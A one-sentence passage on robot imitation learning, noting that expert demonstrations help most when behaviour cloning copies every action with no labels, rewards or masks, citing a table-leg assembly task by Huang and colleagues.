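Expert data are also better when the training method copies everything and has no labels, rewards or masks to separate good actions from bad, as with cloning on Huang and colleagues' table-leg task.
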